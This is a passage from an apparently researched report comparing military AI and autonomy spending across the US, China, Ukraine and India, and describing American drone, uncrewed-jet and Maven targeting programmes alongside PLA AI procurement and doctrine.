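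Ukraine pays for most of its army with taxes and domestic borrowing. Donors have traditionally financed pensions, schools and other civilian spending, which frees Ukrainian revenue for the war. They also give weapons, which strengthen Ukraine without passing through its budget, and some pay Ukrainian factories directly. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine 90 billion euros over two years, and the European Commission proposed using two-thirds of it for military needs. The US Senate appropriators' bill would provide much less, $750 million for security assistance to Ukraine.

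Private investment is smaller still, but it probably matters more for AI than its size suggests, because it goes to the young companies that write the software. At a conference in Lviv in September 2025, Ukrainian officials announced plans for more than $100 million in foreign investment in defence technology as a whole.

### India

India's defence budget for the year from April 2026 is about 7.85 trillion rupees, or roughly $85 billion. Its dedicated AI funding is much smaller. By 2022 the defence ministry was setting aside 1 billion rupees a year, about $13 million, for an agency that funds military AI projects. That was 0.02% of the 2022–23 defence budget.

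In June 2025 the ministry announced 13 emergency contracts worth nearly 20 billion rupees, about 20 times the annual AI fund. They covered drones and loitering munitions, but also body armour, helmets and night sights, so their total value can't be used as an estimate of Indian spending on military AI. The AI fund is a low estimate, because some of the drones may well contain recognition software that the fund did not pay for.

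### The figures side by side

The table pairs each sum with a defence budget for the same year. Only the first row shows a budget in force in August 2026; the others use an older figure or a budget request.

| Country and year | Sum for AI or autonomy | What it covers | Total defence budget | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion (requested) | Uncrewed and remotely operated systems, autonomy technology | $1,009.1 billion (enacted) | 1.3% | Defense Daily; Department of War |
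| United States, fiscal 2027 | $54.0 billion (requested) | Autonomous and remotely operated systems, without counter-drone defences | $1,450 billion (requested) | 3.7% | Department of War |
| China, 2020 | Over $1.6 billion (outside estimate; no official figure) | AI equipment contracts | 1.27 trillion yuan, about $180 billion | 0.9% | Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy; Chinese government |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 110 billion hryvnias (planned) | First-person-view drones, mostly piloted | 2.2 trillion hryvnias, including police and border guards | 5% | Ukrainian government |
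| India, 2022–23 | 1 billion rupees (set aside) | Military AI projects | 5.25 trillion rupees | 0.02% | Indian government |

The ratio column doesn't show how Ukraine and India compare in the share of their budgets they devote to AI. Ukraine's figure is 250 times India's, but it covers millions of aircraft, while India's covers a research fund.

### Four ways to misread the sums

Most of the apparent American surge is money that has been requested but not appropriated. Without the $39.2 billion from Drone Dominance, the 2027 request for autonomous systems falls from $54.0 billion to $14.8 billion. That is 1.3% of the Pentagon's $1,100 billion budget request excluding reconciliation, the same share as in 2026. The Senate appropriators' extra $3 billion for DAWG would raise the share to about 1.6%.

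Drone money also pays for much besides AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion into five parts. The largest, $16.9 billion, would buy uncrewed systems for air, land and sea. Another $14.4 billion would defend more than 250 sites against enemy drones, $13.5 billion would build a supply network of leased sites and shipping containers, and $4.3 billion would go to training and personnel. The remaining $4.5 billion, or 8% of the total, would go to software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together. Some of the purchased drones will have their own software on board, so the 8% figure understates AI spending, but counting the full $53.6 billion as AI would overstate it by much more.

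Exchange rates distort the comparison in the other direction, because a dollar exchanged for yuan or rupees buys more in China or India than in the United States. The World Bank estimates that roughly 3.5 yuan or 20 rupees buy locally what a dollar buys in the United States. At those rates, China's announced 2026 budget is worth about $540 billion and India's about $390 billion. These conversions suit soldiers' pay and locally made drones better than AI, because advanced chips sell at world prices. If an Indian project spent half its money on local engineers at a quarter of American wages and half on imported chips, each dollar would buy about 2.5 times as much as in the United States, compared with four times if all the money went to engineers.

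All four countries' figures leave out secret spending, but to different degrees. The American request lists $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" and leaves the details to classified documents, so the money is at least known to exist. The Congressional Research Service's tables exclude classified funding. China's public total doesn't show how much secret AI work it includes, and Ukraine has good reason to keep Russia from learning what it is buying.

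### Which countries invest "heavily"?

In absolute terms, the United States is spending heavily. Its 2026 request for autonomous systems, $13.4 billion, was about eight times the outside estimate for China. Its AI request for 2027 is larger than most countries' defence budgets, though Congress may fund only a fraction of it. The size of the gap with China is uncertain. If Chinese spending on military AI had grown fivefold since 2020, and each dollar bought twice as much there, China would be getting about $16 billion worth, more than the 2026 American request. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether spending has grown that much. Given the size of China's budget, it is reasonable to guess that it is also spending heavily.

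By share of the defence budget, Ukraine has the best claim to heavy investment, with 4 to 5% going to a single class of drone. That money is for drones, but it gives Ukrainian engineers millions of airframes that could later carry more software. The United States would come close to that share only if Congress approved the reconciliation money. India's published AI funding isn't heavy by either measure, and calling its investment heavy would require counting ordinary military equipment as AI.

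## What was the United States building?

Aircraft accounted for about 70% of the money the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026. In August of that year, these aircraft ranged from small attack drones meant to cost $5,000 each to uncrewed jets costing up to about $30 million each. The armed forces also had missiles that can recognise a ship by its appearance, and software called Maven that helps officers find targets. American officials said people stayed in control of the drones and jets, but the kind of control varied a lot between weapons.

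### From Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Pentagon first tried to buy such weapons in bulk through Replicator, a programme it announced in August 2023. It wanted thousands of cheap, expendable drones and uncrewed boats within two years, mainly to counter China's larger forces in the western Pacific. Two years later the programme was well behind schedule. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion piece, attributes this to unsteady funding, the lack of a permanent home in the Pentagon and stalled progress that drew criticism from Congress.

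Wall Street Journal reporters described more basic problems in September 2025. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, some of the drones were unreliable, and companies could not build others cheaply or quickly enough. Officials had selected some designs that were unfinished or existed only as a concept. The Pentagon also struggled to buy the software Replicator depended on, which was meant to direct an attack by many drones of different makes. DroneXL (2025) adds that several systems repeatedly failed in testing, but it draws on the same Journal article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

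The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved all of Replicator to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under US Special Operations Command, in autumn 2025. Defense One describes this as the end of Replicator. In Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025), senior officials call it a change of name, with more focus on larger, longer-range attack drones.

By March 2026 DAWG was responsible for those larger drones and for small uncrewed boats. Its director, Major General Steven Marks, told senators that having engineers work alongside the troops who would use the weapons had shortened development. Marks (2026) wrote in *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* that "This model works," but the statement contains no quantities, delivery dates or test results against which to check the claim.

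US forces had already used one larger drone, LUCAS, in combat. In *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript of the same hearing, Senator Roger Wicker said that they had just fired it at Iran. LUCAS is a reverse-engineered version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies to coordinates its users load before launch, so a straightforward copy would leave the choice of target to people. Senator Jack Reed said that American forces had used hundreds of one-way attack drones in the first days of the fighting. Wicker called this their first use of such drones in combat, but that is true only of large ones, since American troops had used the small Switchblade in Afghanistan.

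### Cheap attack drones

A separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys attack drones that weigh less than 20 pounds (9 kilograms). Most are first-person-view drones of the kind common in Ukraine. President Donald Trump ordered the effort in June 2025, and the Pentagon has committed $1.1 billion to it.

The programme's first problem was price. Owen West, then its senior adviser, told the senators that American forces had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for a small drone while their adversaries paid about $500. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* gives a target price of $5,000, falling to about $3,000, which is still about six times what West said adversaries pay.

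The Pentagon chooses the drones through four competitions called Gauntlets. Troops fly the entries on missions such as travelling 10 kilometres and hitting a target. They score each drone on how well it performs, and separately on whether they would take it to war. The highest-ranked companies then get orders. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Skycutter, a London company, won the first competition with 99.3 points, about 12 more than the American company Neros.

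| | First competition, February–March 2026 | Second competition, late summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 25 companies invited | 19 companies with 23 designs, after a qualifying round with 49 companies and 79 designs |
| Long-distance result | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 designs tested at long distance reached 15 km |
| Official purchase | 30,000 | About 60,000 |

*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports the second set of results. Some of the huge apparent improvement over six months is surely real, but the Pentagon's two figures count different things. The 24% is a share of drones, while the later figure is for designs, and a design could count as having reached 15 kilometres even if some of its drones crashed on the way. The qualifying round had also removed the weakest entrants. A fair comparison would require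 the success rate of the 1,858 flights in the second competition.

Deliveries were slower than planned. The Pentagon wanted half of the first order within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. On 25 August 2026, more than five months after the competition, its public tracker showed 13,440 of 22,320 drones delivered, or 60%. Officials say they ordered 30,000, which would put deliveries at 45%. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported that only three of the eleven companies had finished delivering. The Pentagon had not yet formally accepted any drones from three companies, including Skycutter, though paperwork may have been the reason.

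The Pentagon probably had enough money. Its $1.1 billion would buy 220,000 drones at $5,000 each, and its goal is a little over 200,000. It has given the deadline both as 2027 and, in West's written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), as January 2028. Roblin says the obstacle is a shortage of parts. Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones a year from cheap Chinese components, which American law bars the US military from using. Few factories outside China make enough motors, batteries and speed controllers. Senator Jeanne Shaheen told the hearing that only one company in the American market, in her state of New Hampshire, produced drone motors.

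The Pentagon had expected shortages. It placed large orders partly so that parts makers would see the demand and expand, so the late deliveries are less damning than they would be for an ordinary purchase. The plan can still fail, because the second order is twice the size of the first and will compete for the same motors.

### How autonomous are the cheap drones?

The War Department calls the 200,000 drones it wants "artificial intelligence-enabled", but the first competition was mostly about range, accuracy and ease of use. West hoped to add autonomy by the second or third competition. Travis Metz, the programme's manager, said the second would push companies towards drones that do not need constant piloting, partly because of electronic warfare.

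Reed asked how the Pentagon would prevent miscalculation with so many autonomous systems in use. Metz replied that operators were "on the loop" 100% of the time and that lawyers were reviewing every step. In military language, a person on the loop supervises a system that can proceed by itself, and stops it if something looks wrong, while a person in the loop approves each attack beforehand.

Being on the loop is a weaker form of control, and it fails if jamming cuts the radio link. Losing the link matters less if the operator has already locked the drone onto a particular vehicle than if the drone is still searching for one. Metz had 28 seconds left to answer and did not say which case the Pentagon had in mind.

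### Uncrewed fighters

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside piloted fighters. They are meant to carry missiles, scout ahead or jam enemy radar with little direction from the fighters' pilots. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44, whose prototypes were called the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The Air Force wants at least 150 CCA by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually.

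The price of each aircraft is classified, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that it is no more than the Air Force's goal of a third of the cost of an F-35, or roughly $30 million. The first 150 aircraft would cost up to about $4.5 billion, excluding software.

The Air Force buys that software separately, from a pool of six suppliers. Three of them have contracts to get theirs ready first, and the Air Force plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. According to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, all six must follow a government-owned technical standard so that any supplier's software can run on either aircraft. Suppliers get their full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

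This is a sensible way to avoid depending on one company. It also means the Air Force could install an update that changes how much a jet decides for itself.

The Air Force says that this will not extend to firing. Its *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and reserves every decision to release a weapon for a human operator. That is a much firmer commitment than Metz's, because it requires a human decision before each shot instead of a chance to stop one. But the operator may be flying another jet and know about the enemy only from the uncrewed aircraft's reports.

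Tests had gone reasonably well by August 2026, with one serious failure. In April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California, and General Atomics stopped its test flights for about six weeks. The company's president, David Alexander, traced the crash to a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Flights resumed in May with corrected software. Air Force officials said the crash had not affected their choice of companies.

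In July a YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile for the first time. The target was digital, so there was no real aircraft for the missile to hit (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). The test shows that the jet can release a missile safely when an operator orders it to. It provides little evidence on the harder problem of whether the jet's software can find an enemy aircraft and tell it from a friendly one. Later that month Anduril's new factory in Ohio finished its first YFQ-44A, four months after starting production (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*).

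By September the Air Force had raised its goal to at least 500 of the jets by 2032, and it also wanted 500 new drones to succeed its MQ-9s, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). If it has only 150 of the jets at the end of the decade, it would need another 350 in two or three years. In November a YFQ-42A fired its first missile from an internal weapons bay, which the YFQ-44A lacks. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) explains that carrying missiles inside keeps the jet harder to see on radar.

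### Missiles that recognise ships

Lockheed Martin builds the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) for the US Navy and Air Force, and it has been in American service since 2018. It was designed for a war in which jamming cuts off satellite signals and radio links, so it finds ships with its own sensors. One sensor detects radar signals from warships, and the missile flies towards them. Closer in, the missile uses a heat-sensing camera to compare the ship's shape with stored descriptions and select where to hit it.

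In 2014, John Markoff of The New York Times described an early test of the missile, conducted in 2013. A bomber's crew directed it for the first half of its flight. The missile then cut its link to them, selected one of three ships without further help, and struck it. The ship was an uncrewed freighter. The Pentagon considered the missile semi-autonomous because, in its view, people had played a sufficient part in choosing the target.

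Whether that label fits a mission depends on whether the crew has identified a particular ship or only a type of ship and an area of sea. In the second case, the missile might have to pick out one warship among dozens of merchant ships in a busy strait.

The Army is buying a similar weapon that launches from land. The first version of its Precision Strike Missile flies to fixed coordinates. In September 2026 the Army gave Lockheed Martin a $1.2 billion contract for a second version that can hit ships and other moving targets, Drew F. Lawrence reported for DefenseScoop.

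### Maven

Maven affects far more decisions than any of these weapons, although it cannot fire anything. It began in 2017 as a project to use software to find vehicles and people in drone video. Palantir builds the current version, the Maven Smart System, under a contract that the Pentagon raised from $480 million to almost $1.3 billion in May 2025. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of the system's image recognition, said that month that Maven had more than 20,000 active users.

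In outline, an officer uses it like this:

1. Maven collects satellite images, drone video, radar data and the locations of intercepted signals, along with the positions of friendly units.
2. Recognition software marks objects that may be military, such as rocket launchers, and puts them on a map.
3. The officer opens a mark, looks at the images behind it and accepts or rejects it.
4. For an accepted target, the software suggests units and weapons that could strike it.
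5. A commander with the authority to order the strike approves or refuses it, often after advice from a military lawyer. Another unit then fires.

Maven's main benefit is that it saves labour. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped to develop the system through repeated exercises. She reported in 2024 that a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a team of roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

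Its recognition software was less impressive. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported the same year that it identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in snow. One member of the corps told Manson they could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, up from 30 without it, which cuts the average time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds. The software has probably improved a lot since 2024, but a faster process still leaves less time to notice any remaining errors.

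US forces used Maven to help identify targets in Iran in 2026, as the Arms Control Association reported. The scale was much larger than in the exercises. Reed spoke of thousands of American strikes within days, and Jean-Marc Rickli has cited a figure of up to 1,000 targets a day for the whole American effort, not for Maven alone. The public evidence does not establish how many of those targets Maven found first or how many of its proposals officers rejected. The rejection rate would be especially useful, because a rate of a third would show that officers' checks were catching something, while a rate near zero would mean either that the software was excellent or that the checks were a formality.

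### Why the hurry?

Officials most often cite competition with China as the reason. At the March hearing, Wicker said that Chinese subsidies and low prices had won Chinese companies more than 90% of the world market for small non-military drones, leaving American drones 5 to 25 times more expensive. Armies use up attack drones like shells, so the ability to keep making them matters as much as the number in stock. The late deliveries support this argument, since the missing parts are mostly those China makes cheaply.

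Speed is the other main reason. Marks pointed to Rubicon, a Russian unit with its own funding and purchasing that hunts artillery and supply points behind the Ukrainian front. He thought Russia's advantage came as much from its organisation as from its drones. Shaheen thought the Pentagon was still too slow. She had visited Odesa two weeks earlier and heard that Ukrainian designers revised their drones every two weeks, while Drone Dominance would hold a competition every six months. People there also told her that American drones cost too much and weren't advanced enough. Metz answered that the programme had invited Ukrainian companies to compete and that two had made it into the first competition.

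These are good arguments for buying many drones quickly, but weaker ones for letting drones choose targets. An army with 200,000 attack drones does not need 200,000 pilots, because a pilot survives each attack and can fly another drone. The number of pilots does limit how many drones can attack at once, so autonomy helps most in a large, sudden battle such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the case for which the Pentagon conceived Replicator.

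Haste also leaves less time for testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half. Most of the favourable results for the new drones and jets come from the offices buying them or the companies selling them. The scores that troops gave the drones at the competitions are a partial exception, which makes them the most useful results.

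### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth had begun reorganising all this before the August appeal. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in early July that Hegseth had ordered that a single manager oversee all uncrewed offensive and defensive systems and report directly to the Pentagon's leadership.

On 30 September he went further and announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at a Marine Corps base (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. It will work on autonomous and robotic weapons ready for use in operations, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). In October Hegseth added that each armed service would set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss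 ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

West now leads the team setting up the command. On 30 November, he and his deputy issued a one-page memo that set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The team was to send instructions to the armed forces and begin defining careers in robotics by 4 December 2026, consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, and have a nominee for commander ready for Trump by 7 January 2027.

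The memo sets out a mission to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. Replicator had much the same aim but suffered from having no permanent home, a weakness that a headquarters with its own purchasing powers could correct. The headquarters would not by itself produce more motors, or software that can manage many different drones at once.

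A command of this kind needs a law from Congress. Under the memo, if Congress does not pass one in time, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

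## What was China building?

In August 2026, the best-documented part of China's military AI was software for finding and tracking targets, particularly ships and submarines. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had also shown off drones, uncrewed vehicles and a swarm experiment. Public evidence of what its troops used from day to day was much scarcer. Outsiders mostly had to rely on what the PLA wanted to buy, what its officers hoped to do and what state television chose to broadcast.

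### "Intelligentized" warfare

In 2020, Xi Jinping described the modernisation of the PLA as a sequence of three steps. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, explain them roughly like this:

- Mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons in large numbers.
- Informatization connects the weapons and collects data from them.
- Intelligentization uses AI to manage the data, speed up decisions and automate weapons.

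After American forces with precision weapons routed Iraq's army in the 1991 Gulf War, the PLA prepared for "local wars under high-tech conditions". In the 2000s it turned to informatization, according to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry. A 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University then made intelligentized warfare the main model of future war, according to *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025).

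The PLA aims to be speeding up all three steps together by 2027, the centenary of its founding, to complete its modernisation by 2035, and to match or surpass the American military by the middle of the century. The Pentagon believes the 2027 goals include preparing to take Taiwan by force, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The PLA has published no AI targets for these dates, so outsiders can't tell whether intelligentization is on schedule. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* says the Pentagon judged in December 2025 that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need. This cautious judgement is more credible because the Pentagon has an interest in stressing Chinese progress when it asks Congress for money.

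Wang and colleagues quote two PLA writers who want software, rather than planners working in advance, to decide which unit strikes which target. The two are from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which would lead a war over Taiwan. Their software would receive target lists in real time, estimate which weapons could hit each target and how much damage they would do, and assign the strikes. The Chinese term for this, "order dispatch", is also what ride-hailing companies call matching drivers with passengers.

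The two authors don't make clear where an officer would approve or stop an attack. They call this a decision-support system, which suggests that people still decide, but they also describe it as "autonomously closing the kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. American officers using Maven accept or reject targets one at a time, and a commander orders the strike.

The PLA wants AI partly for speed. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA plans to paralyse an enemy by striking its command posts, sensors and communications. Those targets may move or go silent within minutes. The PLA also distrusts its own officers. Its list of "five incapables" covers things its commanders often struggle with, such as judging a situation, making independent decisions and handling surprises, and Probasco and colleagues think it wants AI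 partly to make up for these weaknesses. That would be a poor basis for human control, because an officer whose superiors doubt his judgement is less likely to overrule the software.

So far these are mostly plans. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in PLA-linked journals and newspapers. They found many reports of local units using AI to manage warehouses, but only discussions of concepts for using AI to speed up combat decisions or make several machines work together. PLA authors worried about bad data, hacked software and AI that makes mistakes no human would make, but paid little attention to AI acting outside human control or escalating a conflict.

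### Drones, robots and missiles

The table lists the main systems by how far the public evidence goes.

| System | Furthest stage on public record | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| TB-001 combat drone | In service | American researchers and the Japanese military |
| GJ-11 uncrewed jet | Shown flying with a piloted J-20 fighter | Chinese footage only |
| Uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets to accompany piloted fighters | Shown at a parade in September 2025 | Chinese government display |
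| More than 200 drones under one operator | Tested | Chinese state television only |
| Robot dogs, some carrying rifles | Shown in a military exercise with Cambodia in May 2024 | Chinese state television |
| Software that helps missiles tell targets from clutter | Requested | PLA purchase requests only |
| Humanoid soldiers | Long-term ambition | An engineer at a Chinese robot maker |

The evidence is strongest for the TB-001 drone. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) report in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* that the company Tengden sold it to the PLA Rocket Force, which has used it to gather intelligence around Japan and Taiwan. Japan's military has also published sightings of it. These patrols don't show that the drone picks targets by itself.

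The parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 prominently featured uncrewed systems, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade proves little more than that the vehicles exist. Before the event, state media advertised a "high degree of intelligentization". The People's Daily gave three examples, of which only the uncrewed weapons related to combat. The other two were simulations for rehearsing the parade and AI for tracking the equipment.

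The footage of the GJ-11 drone beside a J-20 fighter shows more, since the two aircraft were at least flying together. But a viewer can't tell whether the fighter's crew, someone on the ground or the drone's own software was controlling the drone.

In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested swarm control software on real drones. One operator could direct more than 200 of them, which flew in formation and divided up tasks such as watching several targets at once. The Ukrainian swarm software described earlier had reached only 25 drones in tests and eight in use. But Ukrainian crews fly against an enemy who jams and shoots at their drones, and it is unclear whether anyone tried to disrupt the Chinese ones. Flying in precise formation is also the easier part, and drone light shows already do it.

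A swarm of that size would leave an operator little time to check targets. One American soldier reported an average pace of 45 seconds per target with Maven. At that pace, if each of 200 drones found one possible target, an operator would need two and a half hours to check them all.

The evidence on AI in Chinese missiles comes from a handful of research papers and PLA requests. The PLA has asked for AI that filters clutter, such as stray ground echoes, out of sensor data and helps missiles distinguish targets from their background. It has also sought better homing for torpedoes and laser equipment that lets a drone mark a target for a missile. These requests don't establish what China's missiles can already recognise, or whether a person would choose the individual target before launch.

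In May 2024, Chinese state television showed PLA robot dogs, some with rifles on their backs, in an exercise with Cambodia. The PLA's purchase requests also include robot dogs for observation and surveillance. Humanoid robots are further off. Louis reported that on the eve of the August appeal, Yang Kun, an engineer at the robot maker AgiBot, told CBS News that robot soldiers were the eventual goal and might be possible in five to ten years. AgiBot sells humanoids, which gives him a reason to be optimistic. PLA logistics researchers have more modest hopes, such as robots that carry supplies to dangerous places or repair equipment in the field. They list energy supply, movement control and unreliable algorithms as unsolved problems. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, cites a Stanford finding that AI-powered robots still fail at nine in ten everyday tasks.

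### What the PLA wanted to find

Purchase requests provide the most detailed view of Chinese surveillance and targeting software. Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset themselves. They found no requests for major weapons. Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably experiments.

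The targeting requests were mainly for finding, identifying and tracking objects. The PLA wanted software to follow ships across the ocean by combining satellite images, radar and video, and to recognise vehicles and other objects on land. It also wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (320 kilometres). One request was for software to recognise camouflaged personnel. A weapon that used such software to select targets would belong to the anti-personnel category that the Red Cross wants prohibited, although the software alone isn't a weapon.

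Submarines appear often in the PLA's requests, because American ones are hard for China to detect and could be decisive in a war over Taiwan. Sound bends as it passes through layers of water with different temperatures and saltiness, so a submarine may be audible from one place and silent from another nearby. The PLA asked for AI to predict these layers and to learn the normal background noise of the sea, which would give sonar software a better chance of noticing an unusual sound. It also wanted algorithms that identify the source of a sound and build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects.

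The PLA also wanted surveillance cameras that could detect a person more than 3 kilometres away and a vehicle more than 10 kilometres away. It asked for software that could track at least 350 vehicles at once and face recognition with up to 97% accuracy from a side view. Much of this was for guarding bases and possibly for watching the PLA's own soldiers, whose online gambling may make them vulnerable to blackmail.

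The study is seriously limited because a request shows only what a unit wanted, and Probasco and colleagues could not determine whether suppliers delivered anything that worked. The study also omits secret projects. Other researchers can't easily check its examples because the requests are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually.

### DeepSeek and American chips

Since 2025 many requests have named models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for tools based on these models. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). BusinessWorld's version of the story noted that Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had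 seen, but both counts suggest demand for DeepSeek's models.

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick cite an August 2025 request by a PLA unit for a DeepSeek system to translate text, analyze flight paths and compare images. They also cite requests for help with cyberattacks, propaganda and the command of groups of uncrewed vehicles. A language model would more likely turn a commander's instructions into tasks for the vehicles than steer them, because steering requires faster and more predictable software.

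These requests don't show that DeepSeek works for the PLA, because anyone can download and adapt the models it publishes. The company did not respond to Reuters' questions about military use.

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, partly to slow military work, but the PLA has still asked for them. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested 16 Nvidia H100s to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026.

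They argue that this is a reason to tighten the restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the PLA can't rely on American chips and doesn't need them, but his company has a financial interest in selling them. Many of the requests do require domestic technology, and patents and tenders that Reuters reviewed show military institutions using Huawei's chips. Sixteen H100s are enough to run and adapt a published model, and smugglers could easily hide an order of that size. Training a leading model takes thousands of such chips, so the restrictions probably affect the PLA most by slowing the civilian companies whose models it uses.

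### Civilian companies and universities

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian technology for defence. It dates from 2007, and Xi has made it central to his defence policy. State-owned companies had dominated the arms industry for decades and were often inefficient, so the government lowered some of the barriers that kept other companies out.

In a study of who won the contracts, McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million. Even allowing for the missing prices, this is far below the outside estimate of over $1.6 billion for 2020 alone, so the notices probably cover only a small part of the spending.

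Among the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, companies that declare no state ownership won the most, with 764, but most of those contracts were small. State-owned companies received about 63% of the money, companies that declare no state ownership 26%, and universities and research institutes 11%. The electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to a well-known speech recognition company, won 20, the most of any company without declared state ownership. Its projects included a translation system and a decision-support system.

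The distinction between state and private companies is blurry. A company counted as non-state if it didn't report state ownership, mainly on its own website. That group includes Tengden, which makes the TB-001, although a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute started the company in 2016 and two regional governments invested in it. Tengden is still notable because the PLA had traditionally bought complete weapons only from state companies.

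McFaul and colleagues also found that non-state companies won 61% of the contracts they bid for, almost the same share as state companies, and took this as a sign of real competition. This is weak evidence, because each notice lists only the three best bids and the researchers had selected companies that had already won twice. The growth in awards is better evidence. There were 1,039 between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, although the researchers give it as 16%.

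Chinese universities do applied military work as well as basic research. Seven universities with close ties to the arms industry won 114 contracts between them, including one at Harbin Engineering University for software that reassigns tasks within a swarm of underwater drones. Tsinghua University, one of China's best-known civilian universities, won a contract for software that generates virtual targets for testing drones against AI. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of military links rates as low risk, won five contracts, including one to help uncrewed vehicles interpret their surroundings. Foreign universities that work with such universities may be supporting military research without knowing it.

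The PLA also gains from factories that make civilian products. It has requested ordinary DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google Cloud and Airbus, argues that China's lead in robotics is becoming a military advantage, according to a summary by Vision of Humanity. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States, and Chinese companies had nearly 90% of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025. China also makes at least 90% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors. This manufacturing capacity would help China replace drones quickly in a long war, but it doesn't help much with software, and Urbanski still sees an American lead in autonomy.

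The Pentagon wrote in its December 2025 report that military-civil fusion gives the PLA an "opportunity" to build civilian AI breakthroughs into its weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). The contracts show that the PLA is trying to do this, but outsiders still know little about the results.

### Data, officers and a long peace

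The PLA has not fought a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has very little combat data on which to train or test its AI. PLA researchers complain about the shortage, especially for underwater work and complex air battles, and suggest gathering more data in exercises or generating it in simulations. Software can learn from simulated data to recognize a tank under a net, but only if the simulation's designers think to include the net. The PLA has studied the war in Ukraine closely, and Russia may be able to share some of its data, but the armies there have learned mostly from drones that people fly by hand.

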